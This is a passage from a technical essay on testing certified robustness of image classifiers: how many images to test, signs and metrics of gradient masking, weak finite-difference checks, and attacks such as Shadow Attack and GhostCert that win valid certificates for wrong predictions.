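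Some attacks rely on the certificate being sound. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certified radii to find adversarial examples in fewer steps. If the radii are sound, an attacker can skip the certified region. But an evaluator testing the certificate needs to search that region, because a counterexample could only be there.

### How many images to test

Suppose an attack can find a violation, meaning an adversarial example inside the claimed radius, for a share p of all images. The chance that it finds none among n randomly chosen images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many images are needed to bring this chance below 5% or 1%.

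| Violation rate to rule out | Images needed, 95% confidence | Images needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If an evaluator fixes the attack's settings in advance, chooses 299 images at random and finds no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that this attack would succeed on fewer than 1% of images from the same source.

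The limit covers only violations that the attack can find. If the attack detects only one false radius in ten, the same 299 images are compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10%. Testing the attack on radii that a slower method has already refuted gives some idea of its detection rate, but new failures may be harder to find. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, and expected many defences to overfit to the three fixed attacks in its warm-up round. This risk is a good reason to vary the attacks used to test certificates.

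If a certificate is supposed to be a proof, even one confirmed violation means that the proof or its implementation has an error. Randomized smoothing is an exception because its certificates usually allow a small probability of error, such as 0.1% per image.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness, an evaluator can look for signs of gradient masking. Boenisch and colleagues compiled seven patterns to expect from a network with informative gradients. Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks, and attacks with full access to the network should beat black-box and transfer attacks. Gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones. More steps or a larger budget should raise the success rate, and an attack with no budget limit should always succeed.

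Gomes tested several of these signs on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except in the unlimited PGD column. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from random changes to the image. Gradient clipping limits the size of parameter updates during ordinary training. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences.

| Network | One-step attack | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Unlimited PGD |
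|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD, 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Trained against one-step attacks, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 4.0% |

Gomes judged all but the first network to be masked. The unlimited attack detected masking only in Adversarial Interpolation. The gap between one-step and iterative attacks revealed masking in the second and third networks but was only four points for Feature Scatter. SPSA did much worse than PGD on the network with gradient clipping, as expected for an unmasked network, yet AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to zero. A weak gradient-free attack can therefore make a masked network look unmasked.

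Such tests can also give false alarms. On a network trained against PGD with a budget of 16/255, SPSA did slightly better than PGD, leaving 36% accuracy instead of 38%, although Gomes didn't consider the network masked. The SPSA results are all whole percentages, which suggests that he used about 100 images, so a difference of two points could easily be chance.

The three masked MNIST networks that Boenisch and colleagues built also passed the test with an unlimited attack. The CW attack fooled them on every image, but some of the altered images for one network were completely black, and success of that kind is very little evidence about small perturbations. The networks looked more robust than an ordinary one, since CW needed perturbations of size 1.34 to 1.82 to fool them on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. But with the same budget, a gradient-free attack fooled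 all three far more often than it fooled the ordinary network. PGD's success rate also plateaued as the number of steps and the budget increased, which was another sign of masking.

### Measuring masking

Gomes also wanted a way to measure the degree of masking without running expensive attacks. He tested five metrics:

- The average norm of the loss gradient.
- The cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and from PGD.
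- The average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations after successive steps.
- The error in a linear approximation of the network's output.
- The cosine similarity between the margin's gradient at the image and its gradient at a nearby point on the decision boundary.

The study compared the metrics with how much lower accuracy was under PGD or AutoAttack than under a one-step attack. The two metrics based on PGD's perturbations agreed best with this benchmark, and the one based on the decision boundary agreed worst. Some of this agreement is expected, because the second metric measures whether the one-step attack and PGD move in the same direction, and the benchmark measures whether they are equally successful.

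The best metrics can't distinguish masking from ordinary fragility. The similarity between the one-step and PGD perturbations was 0.72 for the first network in the table and 0.07 for the second, but it was also 0.07 for an ordinary WideResNet-28, which PGD fooled on every image. Feature Scatter scored 0.48, far above the WideResNet, although AutoAttack found many adversarial examples for it that PGD had missed.

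The gradient norm is even less useful for checking a certificate. It was 0.0207 for Feature Scatter and 0.0204 for the network trained against PGD at 8/255, so it didn't distinguish the masked network from the unmasked one. Gomes acknowledges that the metrics are based on intuition and experiments, and that each architecture needs its own benchmark from a robust network. The metrics are averages over many images, so at most they can help an evaluator decide which attacks to try.

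### Correct derivatives can still be uninformative

Finite differences can show whether software has calculated a derivative correctly, but even a correct derivative may poorly predict the margin elsewhere in the perturbation ball. The earlier margin, 0.5 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1), is flat at x = 0, so a finite difference with a step of 0.001 is zero and the check passes. A step of 0.2 would give a slope of −5 and reveal the drop, but in an image with thousands of pixels the evaluator would also have to choose the right direction.

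In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) used finite differences to argue that their defence doesn't mask gradients. The defence replaces each convolutional layer with a short optimisation that represents the layer's input as a combination of a few learned patterns. In networks with 3 to 50 layers, the software's gradients differed from the finite differences by only 0.06% to 0.15%, which is good evidence that the software calculates the gradients correctly.

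PGD can miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. With a budget of 32/255, one version of the defence had 13.7% accuracy under PGD but 2.1% under AutoAttack. A comparison network without the new reconstruction penalty had a smaller gap, 6.1% against 0.6%, so the defence probably doesn't explain all of it. Hou and colleagues also tried BPDA, treating one thresholding step as the identity in the backward pass. Accuracy at 8/255 barely changed, from 53.29% to 53.20%. This suggests that the step's derivative wasn't limiting PGD, but it doesn't rule out other causes of masking.

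The check in *DRIFT* is much weaker. Guesmi and Shafique compared the two kinds of slope for a vision transformer along ten random directions per image. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size, and they concluded that the gradients were informative and unmasked.

Those differences are small, but the slopes are even smaller. The median gradient norm was 1.67. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 values, a typical slope along a random direction would be 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. If the software had returned zero for every gradient, the median difference would have been only about 0.003. The check therefore can't distinguish a correct gradient from a missing one. Measuring the slope along the gradient would be far more sensitive, because the expected slope in that direction is 1.67.

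The steps were also tiny compared with the attack perturbations. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, about 600 times the largest step of 0.01. Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. But if their two directions had length 1, the plot extended only about 0.012 along each, a scale at which most differentiable functions look flat.

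*DRIFT* trains its filters to produce gradients that point in different directions, which makes them harder for an attacker to average. Each gradient could be correct and the average still be of little use to the attacker. With the ResNet-v2, accuracy was 50.1% under AutoAttack with EOT and 58.7% when the attack also used BPDA. The filters are already differentiable, so BPDA replaced a correct derivative with a cruder one and weakened the attack. The relevant upper limit on robust accuracy is therefore 50.1%.

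### Valid certificates for wrong predictions

An attacker can also obtain a valid certificate for an image that the classifier gets wrong. For the three-input classifier, the certified ℓ∞ radius at (1, 1, 1) is 0.5. If the attacker changes all three inputs to 0, the margin becomes −0.5 and the classifier predicts the other class, again with a radius of 0.5. Both certificates are correct, and the certified regions only touch because the two points are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance.

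The same can happen with images that still look normal. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced Shadow Attack, which makes large but smooth changes to an image. In one ImageNet example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered image and gave it a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, achieved this with smaller changes. Their attack, GhostCert, divides the image into objects and other regions, then changes only those that seem most important to the prediction. It looks for a perturbation that makes the classifier choose the wrong class for as many noisy copies of the image as possible, because agreement among those copies determines the radius.

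For one image, the original radius was 0.40. GhostCert changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 4, and the wrong prediction received a radius of 1.23. Shadow Attack needed a distance of 13.28 for a radius of 1.14. With 1,000 noisy copies and an allowed error probability of 0.1%, 1.23 is the largest possible radius at a noise level of σ = 0.5. If that was the noise level for this example, all 1,000 copies got the same wrong label.

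The altered image doesn't refute the original certificate, because a distance of 4 is well outside the radius of 0.40. The two images' certificates are also compatible with each other. If two images have different predictions and both certificates are valid, their certified regions can't overlap, so the distance between the images must be at least the sum of the two radii. Here the sum is 1.63, well below 4. An altered image 1.5 away with the same wrong prediction and radius would have shown that at least one of the certificates was false. Vo and colleagues likewise say that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced".

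GhostCert also often succeeded against stronger smoothed classifiers. Against a group of three networks with σ = 0.25, its success rate was close to 100% when any wrong result counted as a success, compared with about 40% for Shadow Attack. These figures include images for which the classifier declined to answer, following the definition in the appendix. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

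A large radius is therefore poor evidence that a prediction is correct, because a certificate contains no information about how the image was made. To refute a certificate, an evaluator has to compare the size of the change with the original image's radius. The altered image's radius matters only if the two certified regions overlap.
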